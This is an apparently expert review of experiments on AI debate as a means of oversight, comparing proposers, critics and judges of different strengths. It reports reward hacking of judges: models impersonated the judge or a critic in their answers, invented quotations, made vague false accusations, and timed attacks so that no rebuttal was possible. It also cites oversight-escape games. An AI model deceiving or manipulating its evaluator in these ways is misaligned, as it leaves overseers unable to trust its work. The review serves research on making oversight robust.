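Arnesen, Rein and Michael were the first to show that training debaters can make a judge more accurate, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to defend assigned answers to questions about short stories that the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could not read. At each turn the model wrote two alternative speeches. The researchers played out the debate from each, and training favoured the speech that left the judge more confident in the model's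 side.

Over training, the debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate. Consultants also became more convincing with training, but they did not make the judge more accurate. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as they had before training. A second judge that was not used in training ranked the debaters almost exactly as the first had. It agreed with the first judge much less about the consultants, which had apparently learned what worked on one particular judge.

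Rebuttal seems to have contributed little. The judge reached 77% accuracy in debates and 75% in double consultancy, which has no rebuttals. It was as accurate in debates with one round of speeches, where neither debater could respond to the other, as in debates with two. The judge benefited mainly from seeing evidence for both answers, and that evidence came from a text it could not otherwise see. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence about debaters that choose their own answers and have no information the judge lacks.

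### Kenton and colleagues: a critic that protects the judge

In their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues removed both the assigned answers and the hidden text. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they kept frozen, meaning that training never changed it. When the judge tried to solve the validation problems (those held back from training) by itself, it got 66.7% right. The model they trained started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. They compared four arrangements:

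- **Solo proposer:** the judge reads a solution and decides whether its final answer is correct.
- **Critic:** the judge also reads a critique of the solution.
- **Critic and rebuttal:** the proposer also answers the criticism.
- **True rewards:** a program compares the final answer with the known one. This gives a rough upper limit.

Accuracy on the validation problems peaked at 72.6% for the solo proposer, 74.7% with a critic and 77.3% with true rewards. The critic thus recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by relying on a judge instead of the answers. That percentage is uncertain because it depends on a single run with true rewards and the analysis treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent.

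The difference after the peak matters more, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and so cannot stop training there. The solo proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy and the judge's MCC fell. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy stayed close to its peak.

The solo proposer misled the judge mainly by writing comments in the name of the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. On one counting problem, it answered 128 instead of the correct 704. Its solution included remarks that the critic could find no flaws, although there was no critic, and that the judge would find the logic clean. The judge accepted the answer. During training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

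With a real critic, the proposer did not develop these tricks. The critic learned to point out steps that the proposer had skipped, which often convinced the judge, and to complain about ambiguities in the problem, which rarely did. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions and often conceded early in training, but by the end it almost never did, because its reward was highest when the judge rejected the solution. A critic prompted to argue against the solution ended up behaving the same way. Proposers also learned to ignore instructions that conflicted with their reward. Those told to give wrong answers reached about the same peak accuracy as the others.

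#### What the word limits do

These results depended on restricting the critic. In preliminary runs without a length limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues explain in their summary of the work that accuracy then collapsed. They then limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding the limit, and left the debaters' private reasoning unrestricted. They think that without a restriction like this, judge hacking is probably the default result of training with debate.

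A critic limited to 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error, even to a judge who would have understood a longer explanation. Debate already relies on false arguments having flaws that someone can state briefly, and a word limit makes that condition stricter. The critic also still has a reason to manipulate the judge. With the 150-word limit, the critic used more bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debate, although the proposer's accuracy held up.

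#### Weaker judges

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The solo proposer hacked this judge faster than the standard one. Adding a critic helped, and adding a rebuttal helped more. With both, the proposer under the weak judge was almost as accurate as the proposer under the standard judge with only a critic. Adding a rebuttal did not help with the standard judge.

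Accuracy improved even though both sides argued badly. Facing the weak judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. The proposer used capital letters and accusations in its rebuttals.

Kenton and colleagues say that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model in training. Wang asked whether this gap or the judge's own quality matters. In one comparison, a judge with a larger lead over the model it judged was fooled 3.5 times sooner than a better judge with a smaller lead. Across twelve pairings, judges better at telling right from wrong answers ended up less deeply fooled. These results suggest that a lead does not protect a poor judge, but twelve pairings are too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Almost all of Wang's judges were also larger than the models they judged, so the results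 barely test what happens when the judge is weaker.

### Wells and colleagues: a critic that misleads the judge

In concurrent work that Kenton and colleagues discuss, Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on competition mathematics, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. During training, the proposer's accuracy on new problems rose to a level between those of a solo proposer and a proposer trained with true rewards. Meanwhile, the judge got worse, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

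The critic had learned to attack every solution harshly but vaguely, for instance by saying that it did not meet the standard of a complete proof. The same strategy took longer to work on a stronger judge. Each setup had only one training run, so the ranking of the methods is tentative, but the critic's strategy follows naturally from the rules of the game.

The critic gets a higher reward when the judge rejects the solution, whether or not the solution is correct. Suppose the solution is correct and the judge would accept it if the critic conceded. Conceding then brings a reward of 0, while a false accusation that persuades the judge one time in ten brings 0.1 on average. A human critic who made false accusations would eventually lose credibility, but a frozen judge doesn't remember earlier debates. Always attacking is therefore the better strategy unless the judge penalizes bad attacks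 within the same debate.

Having the last word makes this easier. In the longer version of the game, the critic spoke both before and after the proposer's reply. It learned to say at first that the solution seemed correct, which left the proposer nothing to rebut, and then to denounce the solution once the proposer could no longer reply. Even in the shorter version, the critic had an advantage because it saw the solution before writing, while the proposer had to prepare for any attack.

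Kenton and colleagues attribute part of the difference between the two experiments to the problems they used. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems, so Wells and colleagues limited its responses to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. When most solutions are correct, a critic seldom has a real error to find, and false accusations become its main source of reward. The critic also had more room to make false accusations, since 768 tokens is several times the length of a 150-word critique. Llama 3.1 8B may also have been closer in ability to Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge, which likewise accepted its critic's false claims.

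### Selecting arguments instead of training on them

Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment (2026) used best-of-N selection to imitate training. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model judged each debate by answering yes or no, and the score was the probability it gave to "yes".

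To imitate a proposer trained to win, the researchers draw n solutions at random and keep the one with the highest score. Each of the 50 solutions has a 2% chance of selection when n is 1, but the highest-scoring one has an 18% chance (1 − (49/50)^10) when n is 10. They imitate a trained critic in the same way, by keeping the critique that lowers the score most. This lets them strengthen one side at a time, but each question requires about 52,500 responses and costs about $500, so they used few questions.

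With no critic, selecting more strongly for answers the judge scored highly raised the proposer's score on programming problems but lowered its accuracy. On visual puzzles, accuracy rose by about 20 points. Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on programming and on formal proofs in the language Lean. Adding a rebuttal further raised accuracy on programming and the puzzles but reduced it on the proofs. Debate helped more on programming and the puzzles than giving the proposer the same number of extra tokens to think with, while on the proofs the extra thinking helped more.

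Selecting better critiques made no clear difference to the proposer's accuracy, but this does not rule out an effect. Stronger selection makes the result noisier because it rests on fewer critiques, and on some tasks accuracy was already so high that a better critic could add little.

On five of the ten programming problems, better critiques did help, mostly because they contained a numerical counterexample. One solution gave a formula for how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a centre with two neighbours, the formula gives 6. The calculation in a weak critique also gave 6, so it found no error, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. The calculation in a strong critique gave 4, and the judge's figure fell to zero. The correct number is 5, because it takes one step to reach the first neighbour and, on average, four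 more to reach the other. The strong critique was right that the formula fails but had the wrong number, and the judge evidently did not check it.

In a follow-up analysis published with the study, extra critiques helped considerably when the researchers averaged the judge's scores across them. Using only the most damaging critique added little, except on programming tasks with a rebuttal. Much of the benefit may therefore come from a steadier score rather than a more determined opponent.

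### Whether the critic needs training

Kenton and colleagues say it is essential to train the critic alongside the proposer, because in their preliminary experiments using a frozen critic worked no better than using none, or worked worse. They give no figures for these runs. Arcadia Alignment, however, found that an untrained critic was enough on most questions. The proposers were under very different amounts of pressure, which helps reconcile the two findings.

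A frozen critic always misses the same kinds of error. A proposer can learn which errors those are over a long training run, but choosing the best of ten or twenty solutions gives it little chance to. Reinforcement learning can also discover a trick that works on every question, such as impersonating the judge, whereas selection cannot because it treats each question separately. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of their training problems, what the proposer learned about convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than what it learned about mathematics.

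The critics may also have differed in quality. Elasky and colleagues found that, without training, a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Arcadia Alignment's critic was a much stronger model than its one-word judge and was instructed not to concede.

Wu and colleagues' *RLAC* (2025) compares a fixed critic with a trained one on programming tasks. The critic names a likely fault, and a validator outside the game tests whether the fault is real. The proposer reached 92.1% and stopped improving with the fixed critic, but reached 93.3% with a critic that trained alongside it. The gain is small, and the critic in this game cannot win with a false accusation. So an untrained critic may be enough for mild optimisation, and training probably helps when someone checks the critic's claims. The case that training is essential when only a model judges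 the claims rests on Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs.

### Proposer accuracy or judge accuracy

Wells and colleagues' experiment produced a more accurate proposer but not a more accurate judge. This is possible because training depends on the difference in reward between right and wrong answers, so the proposer can improve even when some of the judge's verdicts are wrong.

Suppose 80% of solutions are correct. A harsh judge accepts 20% of the correct solutions and 5% of the wrong ones, so only 35% of its verdicts are right. A lenient judge accepts 95% of the correct solutions and 80% of the wrong ones, so 80% of its verdicts are right. With either judge, the average reward is 0.15 higher for a correct solution than for a wrong one, so the proposer has the same incentive to be right. Arcadia Alignment likewise argues that a judge can improve a proposer without becoming more accurate,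 provided its verdicts are informative on average.

Proposer accuracy is the right test if developers only want the proposer's first answer, as Kenton and colleagues plan. They would discard the critic after training, and they compare it to a defence lawyer who argues as forcefully as possible whatever the facts, and who may lie. If anyone uses the verdicts, for example to decide whether to release an answer or to catch a misbehaving model, the judge's accuracy matters directly, and a judge that rejects most correct solutions is useless.

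Judge accuracy also matters as a warning. In the example, the difference of 0.15 is an average over the solutions that the proposer currently writes. Training will favour the wrong solutions that the judge accepts, so the difference may shrink or reverse. A falling MCC shows that the judge's verdicts are becoming less correlated with the truth, possibly before the proposer's accuracy suffers.

Kenton and colleagues measure proposer accuracy by checking only the final answer, so a solution with faulty reasoning can count as correct. They also train one model as both proposer and critic, so the model they would release has learned, as a critic, to invent quotations. Its accuracy in mathematics does not show whether that habit carries over to other tasks.

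### Proposed repairs

Word limits have the best evidence, since training in Kenton and colleagues' experiment collapsed without them and was stable with them. But they addressed one judge's weakness for long arguments, and a judge with a different weakness would need a different restriction. Two other ideas failed even without a critic. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking, and making the proposer write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy.

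A rebuttal lets the proposer expose a false accusation. Rebuttals helped Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge but not their standard one, and they helped Arcadia Alignment's proposers on two of three kinds of task. *When does debate help a weak judge?* found that, in debates without training, removing the rebuttals barely changed the quality of the verdicts, and most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Rebuttals could still be useful in training, where their main purpose is to make bluffing less rewarding, because a critic that has never trained against the judge has less practice at bluffing.

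Wells and colleagues suggest simultaneous final statements, so that neither side has the last word. Arnesen and colleagues already used simultaneous speeches, but each of their debaters had its own answer to defend. A critic has to read a solution before criticising it, so only the closing statements can be simultaneous. This alone would not stop a critic that first agrees and then attacks, because the proposer still could not answer an accusation first made at the end. The judge would also have to ignore new accusations in closing statements, and a judge that is swayed by emphatic language may fail to do so.

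Penalising spurious critiques deals with the incentive itself, but someone has to decide which critiques are spurious. If the proposer decides, it will gain by calling every critique spurious. If the judge decides, the penalty is only as reliable as that judge, which the critic is already hacking. *RLAC* avoids the problem by running a test or consulting a reference source. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) adapts the method to questions about social situations in video clips, where neither is possible, and relies on a frozen model to settle disputes. A program could still do part of the checking by confirming that each passage the critic quotes appears in the solution, which would have caught the invented quotations.

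Others would change the judge. Carro and colleagues propose replacing it with a panel, and Zhou had the judge write down its own answer before considering the proposer's. Zhou's judge then accepted about 1% of the wrong solutions, compared with 72% when it was only told to recompute the answer as part of its check. But the judge could solve about 93% of these problems unaided. On a problem it can't solve, committing to an answer first gives it nothing reliable to compare the proposer's answer with.

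## Debaters and judges of similar strength

A judge as capable as Zhou's may gain little from a debate. Judged debate relies on debaters of about equal strength, but if the judge is as strong as they are, it can already find most of the errors a critic would point out.

### Four ways to measure a strength gap

Whether a judge is as strong as the debaters depends on the measure. Researchers use at least four:

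- Solving: the share of problems a participant gets right when working alone.
- Classifying: how well it tells correct answers from incorrect ones when someone else supplies the answer.
- Winning debates: how often judges side with it, often expressed as an Elo rating, as in chess.
- Access to information: what it can see, such as a text hidden from the judge.

These measures can give different results. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of a set of visual puzzles, but it correctly classified another model's answers as right or wrong about 76% of the time. In two other pairings of a larger and a smaller model, the larger one solved about 9 percentage points more problems alone. The larger model was much better at classifying answers in one pairing but worse in the other.

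The same 19 people served as both debaters and judges in the 2023 experiments by Michael and colleagues, so debaters and judges were about equal in ability and differed only in access to the story. A critic can also win more debates without knowing any more, by learning to bluff a fixed judge.

If the judge must accept or reject an answer, the classification score is the most relevant measure. The critic-judge gap is the critic's classification score minus the unaided judge's score.

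### Why an equal critic's verdict adds nothing

Suppose a judge and a critic each label a proposed answer correct or incorrect, without giving a confidence level. Each is right with probability q, and their mistakes are independent. Correct and incorrect answers are equally common.

They are both right with probability q², and then the judge should obviously keep its verdict. They disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). Two equally reliable verdicts then cancel out, so the judge can do no better than toss a coin. Its accuracy is

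q² + ½ × 2q(1 − q) = q² + q − q² = q

which is what it was without the critic. If q is 0.75, both are right in 56.25% of cases and they disagree in 37.5%. The coin gives the right answer in half of the disagreements, or 18.75% of all cases, which brings the total back to 75%.

Whether the two agree does indicate which verdicts to trust. When they agree, they are right 90% of the time, and when they disagree, the judge is guessing. This helps if someone can pass the disputed cases to a better judge, but it doesn't make this judge more accurate on average.

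A critic that is right 90% of the time can raise a judge's accuracy from 75% to 90%, but only if the judge sides with the critic in every disagreement, so the judge's own opinion has no effect on the outcome. The judge also has to know that the critic is better, because tossing a coin to settle each disagreement would give only 82.5% accuracy.

Adding a third equal and independent verdict helps because it breaks ties. If each verdict is right with probability q, the majority of three is right with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q), which is 0.844 when q is 0.75. The proposer can't supply the third verdict, since it normally endorses its own answer whether or not the answer is correct. Correlated errors reduce the gain. If the three participants always give the same verdict on half the questions and are independent on the rest, the majority is right 79.7% of the time. If they always give the same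 verdict on every question, the majority is right 75% of the time, the same as a single participant.

Relaxing the other assumptions can make an equally strong critic's verdict useful. Suppose each participant knows the answer to half the questions and guesses the rest, so each is still right 75% of the time. If each honestly says when it knows, the judge can follow whichever one does and reach 87.5%. But a critic rewarded for winning has a reason to sound sure every time. The verdict can also help when correct answers are more common than incorrect ones. If 70% of answers are correct and the judge knows this, it can accept the answer whenever the two verdicts conflict and be right 82.5% of the time overall.

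This calculation leaves out the most important factor, which is that critics give reasons. Let r be the probability that the judge settles a disagreement correctly after reading them. The judge's accuracy is then q² + 2q(1 − q)r. With q at 0.75, accuracy rises to 86% if r is 0.8 and falls to 71% if r is 0.4. So a critic as strong as the judge helps mainly by giving reasons the judge can check, and it does harm if its reasons mislead the judge more often than not. Reasons are often easier to check than to find. For example, a judge that would never have thought of the 30-kilometre road in the cyclist question can still check the arithmetic.

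### Five pairings of debaters and judges

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues reported tests of five pairings of models. In each pairing, a stronger model acted as both proposer and critic, and a weaker model from the same developer acted as judge. Three pairings worked on 976 competitive programming problems, for which hidden tests determine whether a program is correct. The other two worked on 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from a few example grids and producing the exact output grid. The judge could see everything except the tests and the correct grids, which the debaters couldn't see either.

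The proposer wrote a solution, and the critic said whether it agreed and why. Both then made two rounds of speeches before the judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy baseline, only the proposer spoke.

Most solutions were correct, so the researchers used macro-F1, which, like the MCC, gives a judge little credit for accepting everything. F1 measures how well a judge detects one kind of answer. It is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), so false alarms and misses both lower it. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for detecting correct answers and the F1 for detecting incorrect ones. If 60.8% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts them all has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of 0.378.

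The gaps and gains below are in points, where one point is 0.01 macro-F1. The critic-judge gaps are estimates based on the error counts and scores that Elasky and colleagues published.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone: debater, judge | Critic-judge gap | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | 19 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | 18 | 14.0 |
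| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | 12 | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | −6 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | 1 | −0.2 |

Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no detectable difference in the last two. Giving the judge a simpler prompt reduced the first gain to 7.3 points, so the gains ranged from about 7 to 16 points.

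The critic-judge gap separates the three pairings that benefited from the two that didn't, but it doesn't predict which of the three gained most. The difference in solving ability doesn't separate the two groups, because it is almost the same for the first pairing as for gpt-oss. Elasky and colleagues also considered whether debate works when a model is better at checking answers than at producing them. All five pairings met this condition, so it can't explain why only three benefited.

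Where debate helped, it mainly made judges less likely to accept wrong solutions. Wrongful acceptances fell by 7 to 10 percentage points as a share of all cases, while wrongful rejections hardly changed.

Extra text alone did not have this effect. On the programming problems, the researchers gave the two Qwen judges a second consultant, which wrote and defended its own solution. The larger judge's score did not change detectably, and the smaller judge's fell by 5.6 points.

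A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the researchers' own account of the work, objected that macro-F1 is higher for any judge that divides its verdicts more evenly, even one that guesses. The researchers calculated in reply that, in the first pairing, judges that guessed at random but accepted as often as the real ones would score only about one point higher in debate than in consultancy, compared with the 14 points observed. Ordinary accuracy also rose in all three pairings, by 8 to 11 percentage points.

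#### Rebuttals

In the three pairings that benefited, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. Leaving out the rebuttals roughly halved the number of tokens on the programming problems. Kenton and colleagues also found in 2024 that cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference. However, none of these debaters had trained against the judge. In the later training experiment, a rebuttal did help the weakened judge.

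### Verification and testimony

A judge can check a critic's objection, or treat it as testimony and believe or dismiss it without checking. The same objection can have very different effects in the two cases.

In one programming problem, the proposer's program had to build a tree whose branches added up to a requested total. The critic pointed out that the program accepted totals too small for any tree. The judge worked out that a tree with three nodes needs a total of at least 5, tried a smaller total and saw that the program would wrongly accept it. Without the critic, the same judge had rerun the examples from the problem statement, added one trivial case and approved the program.

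A gpt-oss judge missed a similar opportunity. The critic correctly said that the program failed when the input was zero, but misstated the program's output. The judge drew up a table in which the program handled zero as a special case, though the code contained no such case. The judge then dismissed the objection and reported 99% confidence.

To see how common this was, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus label the judges' replies. They counted a reply as verification if the judge did some work of its own, such as tracing the code or constructing a counterexample. The figures below are the percentages of correct verdicts that included such work.

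| Judge | Proposed answer only | Consultancy | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94 | 99 | 97 | 98 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78 | 88 | 100 | 91 |
| Opus 4.5 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67 | 82 | 16 | 31 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61 | 67 | 25 | 53 |

The two judges that gained nothing from debate checked much less when a critic was present. The researchers conclude that debate needs a critic that is better than the judge and a judge that checks what the critic says. Their data can't show whether debate needs both conditions or only one, because both held in three pairings and neither held in the other two.

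It is also unclear how much the first three judges relied on their own checks. In all three pairings, judges that saw the critic's view scored within 3 points of the critic, as they would if they simply copied it. *When does debate help a weak judge?* says that much of the benefit probably comes from the critic's better classifications and that the judges were likely "rubber stamping". When the critic was wrong, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it identified correctly, fell from 0.875 to 0.466. Part of this drop would have happened anyway, because critics make more mistakes on hard questions. But a judge can write out a check and still follow the critic, and nobody compared the labels with a human reader's.

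#### A small sample and a minimum level of ability

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the researchers present their proposed rule as a hypothesis. The two null results don't rule out small benefits, because the tests could reliably detect only gains of more than about 3 points for gpt-oss and 5 for the smaller Qwen pairing.

In June 2026 they added olympiad mathematics and shifted their emphasis to the judge. They now say that debate helps once the judge passes a minimum level of ability, which varies by subject, and starts to check arguments instead of summarising them. The macro-F1 scores in mathematics were:

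| Debater and judge | Proposed answer only | Consultancy | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate beat consultancy in the first two pairings, so the researchers count them as successes. But consultancy did worse than showing the judge the bare answer in all three pairings, which made it an easy baseline to beat. Compared with the bare answer, debate helped only in the first pairing. It made no difference for gpt-oss and may have harmed the smallest judge's performance.

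The idea of a minimum level is plausible but hard to test so far, because the researchers can only place a judge above or below that level by looking at how it behaves in debates. The gpt-oss judge counts as below the level in programming and above it in mathematics.

### Replacing the judge with an equal

The most direct test of a judge as strong as the debaters is a further experiment by Elasky and colleagues. They reused the programming debates from their first pairing unchanged and replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the model that had played the proposer and the critic.

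| Judge | Proposed answer only | Consultancy | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.847 | 0.837 |

Debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. Debate worked as well as before, but the stronger judge could now find most of the flaws in an argument without a critic's help.

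The remaining 3.3 points were statistically significant, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 5.8. With the simpler prompt, the gain was 1.9 points and no longer significant, although the critic's opening alone still added 5.7 points to the bare answer. A critic identical to the judge can therefore help a little. It may have noticed a flaw that the judge missed but could then confirm. The two were also not quite equals at the task, because the judge was instructed to be more sceptical of the proposer.

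### The information gap in earlier experiments

The first experiments with people found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people who knew a long text write one argument for a correct answer and one for an incorrect answer. Judges who only had time to skim the text were no more accurate with these arguments than without them. Judges did improve when they received passages that a person had selected from the text.

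One explanation was that the debaters had no chance to answer each other. The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments and again found the judges did about as well without arguments as with them.

Michael and colleagues got their positive result with the same kind of question, but with a much larger information gap. Their judges had no direct access to the story, and in 91% of debates they began with between 45% and 55% confidence in either answer. The debaters, many of them from a university debating team, could show short quotations that the software marked as genuine. Judges could ask for more rounds in exchange for a small deduction from their score. On average, the judges saw 3.5% of the story.

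The judges and debaters in that experiment differed only in what they had read. In terms of the earlier calculation, the judge was close to guessing, each debater usually knew the answer, and the genuine quotations gave the judge something to check. Debaters therefore don't need to be cleverer than the judge for debate to work, as long as they know something the judge doesn't and can prove it.

The debaters also have to find the right evidence. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had left out important evidence. Weak use of evidence may explain why debate lost its advantage with GPT-4 debaters, which quoted less than half as much of the story per round as the human debaters and often repeated themselves. Michael and colleagues caution that they tested only one narrow kind of expertise gap, and that gaps in reasoning skill might affect debate differently.

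Kenton and colleagues tested both kinds of gap in 2024. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated questions from nine datasets before four judges: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. When the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, every judge except Gemma 7B was more accurate with debate than when answering alone. But all four judges did better still when they could read the article themselves.

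Without a hidden article, the results depended on the judge:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, no hidden article |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the debates and that Gemini 1.5 Pro had nothing to gain from debaters no stronger than itself. They consider the two judges between these in strength the fairest test of debate, and debate helped those judges a little or not at all. Khan and colleagues also found that debate didn't help on questions without hidden text when the same model debated and judged.

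The judges' errors fit the distinction between verification and testimony. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 logic puzzles that the strongest judge got wrong after a debate. In 11 of them, the judge itself had made a logical error. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge did not use this information.

Telling judges to reason in writing before deciding did not solve this, and sometimes lowered accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suggest that weaker judges then replaced the debaters' better reasoning with their own. Asking a judge for more reasoning therefore doesn't ensure that it checks an objection, because it may reason about the question instead.

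### When the debaters are far ahead

Debate may add little when the judge is as strong as the debaters, but a judge that is too weak cannot follow the arguments, as the results for Gemma 7B suggest. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how oversight changes as the overseen model becomes increasingly more capable than its overseer in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*.

They treated oversight as a game between a guard and an opponent that tries to get past it. In their debate game, the judge was the guard and wins by choosing the correct answer. Another model argued both sides for three rounds. Each model received one rating as a guard and another as an opponent. If the guard's rating is G and the opponent's is H, the guard's chance of winning is

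1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

so equal ratings give 50%. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' replies.

Engels and colleagues found that models with higher general ratings were better judges, but not more successful debaters, on questions that invite common misconceptions. They expected the debating result because a more able model argues both sides better. They found similar patterns on two of three other datasets. On the third, neither judging nor debating improved much with higher ratings.

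They used the fitted trends to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model were 400 points ahead of its overseer, a gap at which people would prefer its replies about 91% of the time. The estimate for debate was 51.7%. For the other three games, which involved finding a hidden culprit, detecting sabotaged code and containing an AI in a simulated escape, the estimates ranged from 9.4% to 13.5%. All four rates fall further as the gap grows.

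At a gap of 400 points, the debate judge is only slightly more accurate than random guessing. Debate looks by far the safest of the games because a judge that picks a side at random is right 50% of the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games.

This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data. The models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, so the widest possible gap in the experiments was 274 points. Each dataset contributed only 20 questions. The researchers also didn't measure how well the judges answered without a debate, so better judges may simply have known more of the answers. And because one model argued both sides, the experiment provides little evidence about a strong dishonest debater facing a weaker honest one. Its clearest result is that the outcome depends heavily on the judge's ability, which agrees with the later emphasis on a minimum level of that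 ability.

### Harm or only no benefit

The experiments so far give little reason to think that having a judge only as strong as the debaters is harmful in itself. When Elasky and colleagues used the same model as judge and debaters, the judge did slightly better with a debate than without one. In the gpt-oss pairing on programming problems, the critic was about 6 points worse than the judge at classifying answers. Adding the critic's opening statement lowered the judge's score by 1.6 points, which was within the margin of error.

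The main evidence of harm is that Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse after judging its own debates than when it answered directly. One difference from the 2026 experiments is that Kenton and colleagues assigned the debaters opposite answers, so one of them always had to defend a wrong answer. Even a judge that would have been right alone therefore heard the best case an equally strong model could make for the wrong answer. The critics in the 2026 experiments could agree, and often did when the solution was correct. Kenton and colleagues also point out that developers train and select models for answering questions directly, so a model may judge debates less well than its general ability suggests.

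In mathematics, the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, scored 0.625 both with the bare answer and with the critic's opening, but only 0.575 after the full debate. The paper reports no significance test for this drop. If the drop is real, the likely cause is that the judge was too weak to assess the further arguments, rather than the small difference between the critic and the judge.

When the debaters and judge are equally strong, debate usually improves accuracy slightly or not at all, and its main drawback is the extra computing. On the programming problems, a full debate in the first Qwen pairing used nearly three times as many tokens as showing the judge only the answer. Accuracy is more likely to fall when the rules require someone to argue for a false answer or when the judge can't tell good reasons from bad ones. Carro and colleagues also ran tests with judges of several strengths.

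### What to check before using debate

Elasky and colleagues recommend testing the models on a sample of the intended task before relying on debate. The first step is to check whether the critic classifies proposed answers more accurately than the judge. Both classify the same answers without any debate speeches, and a program or an expert supplies the correct labels. If the critic is no more accurate, its verdict adds little, and any benefit has to come from reasons that the judge can check.

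A small sample is enough to detect only a large gain. On 120 puzzles, Gemini gained 14.0 points, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 23 points. Nearly a thousand programming problems were too few to reliably detect gains of one or two points.

The next step is to find out whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. Reading the judge's explanations is not enough, since the gpt-oss judge supported its mistake with a detailed but invented table. The informative cases are those where the critic is wrong, because a judge that checks the critic's claims and a judge that copies them should then give different verdicts. These cases tend to be harder than average, so even a careful judge would look credulous. A tester could avoid this problem by taking answers that the judge classifies correctly without a critic, adding a false objection to each, and counting how often the judge changes its verdict.

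Both checks need questions with known answers, but debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can easily grade. A critic that is much better than the judge at finding bugs in short programs may be no better at finding flaws in a research plan, where the judge may also have no equivalent of running a test case. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to such tasks.

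## People, models and panels as judges

To test whether debate helps judges, researchers need to know what the judges believed beforehand. Otherwise they credit the debate with knowledge the judges already had. Suppose 60% of judges choose the right answer out of two after a debate. If 40% would have chosen it without the debate, the debate helped, but if 75% would have, it did harm.

Earlier research on oversight may contain a mistake of this kind. Bowman and colleagues (2022) reported that people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations about exam questions and found that people did best when they sent the model no messages. They suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to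 the rest. For example, a person who knows 40% of the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest will score about 70%. If the model is right 75% of the time, the person can beat both that score and the model's without assessing any arguments, because copying the model whenever they don't know the answer gives 40% + 60% × 75% = 85%.

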